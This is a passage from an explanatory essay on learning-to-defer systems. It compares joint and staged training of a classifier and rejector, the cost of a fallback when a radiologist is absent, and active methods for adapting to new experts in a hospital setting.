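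Researchers who favour joint training would say that much of this effort is unnecessary. Mozannar and Sontag want the model to adapt to its expert, and expect the largest gains where data or capacity is limited. Charusaie and colleagues describe allocating the classifier's capacity to cases where the human is weak. On this view, the training is meant to make the classifier specialise. If the expert is reliable and always available, the classifier doesn't need to be accurate on the expert's cases, and a small model that stays accurate on them makes more mistakes on the cases it does answer.

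This is correct for the system loss. In the invented hospital, a staged system would make 15 more mistakes per 1,000 patients, and the expert's absence that it guards against may never happen.

Joint training can also adapt to a new expert without collecting a large new dataset. Charusaie and colleagues propose a method for a hospital that receives new radiologists. The hospital starts with a set of candidate models of where a radiologist goes wrong, asks the radiologist only about cases on which the candidates disagree, and uses the answers to eliminate candidates. The remaining model then predicts the radiologist's mistakes on other labelled cases, and the hospital fits a new classifier and rejector to those predictions. Halving the error takes about four times as many expert answers when cases are chosen at random, but only a roughly constant number of extra answers with this method.

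That result assumes that some classifier and rejector in the chosen classes make no errors together, and that the radiologist's mistakes can be predicted perfectly from the image. Real radiologists' mistakes won't be that predictable. Retraining also helps only when there is a new radiologist to question. On a day with no radiologist, the hospital still has to use the classifier it has. The same is true of methods that adapt only the rejector, such as that of Mou and colleagues.

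The spare classifier removes much of the disagreement, because the team can specialise and still have a sound fallback. The case for adding one depends on why the first model is small. If memory is the limit, a hospital with room for two small classifiers also has room for one larger classifier. In the lymph node models of Wilder and colleagues, going from 20 hidden units to 50 erased joint training's advantage when all errors counted equally. A larger frozen classifier would then be simpler to maintain. If the model is small because there are few labelled cases, a larger one may memorise them, so two small classifiers make more sense.
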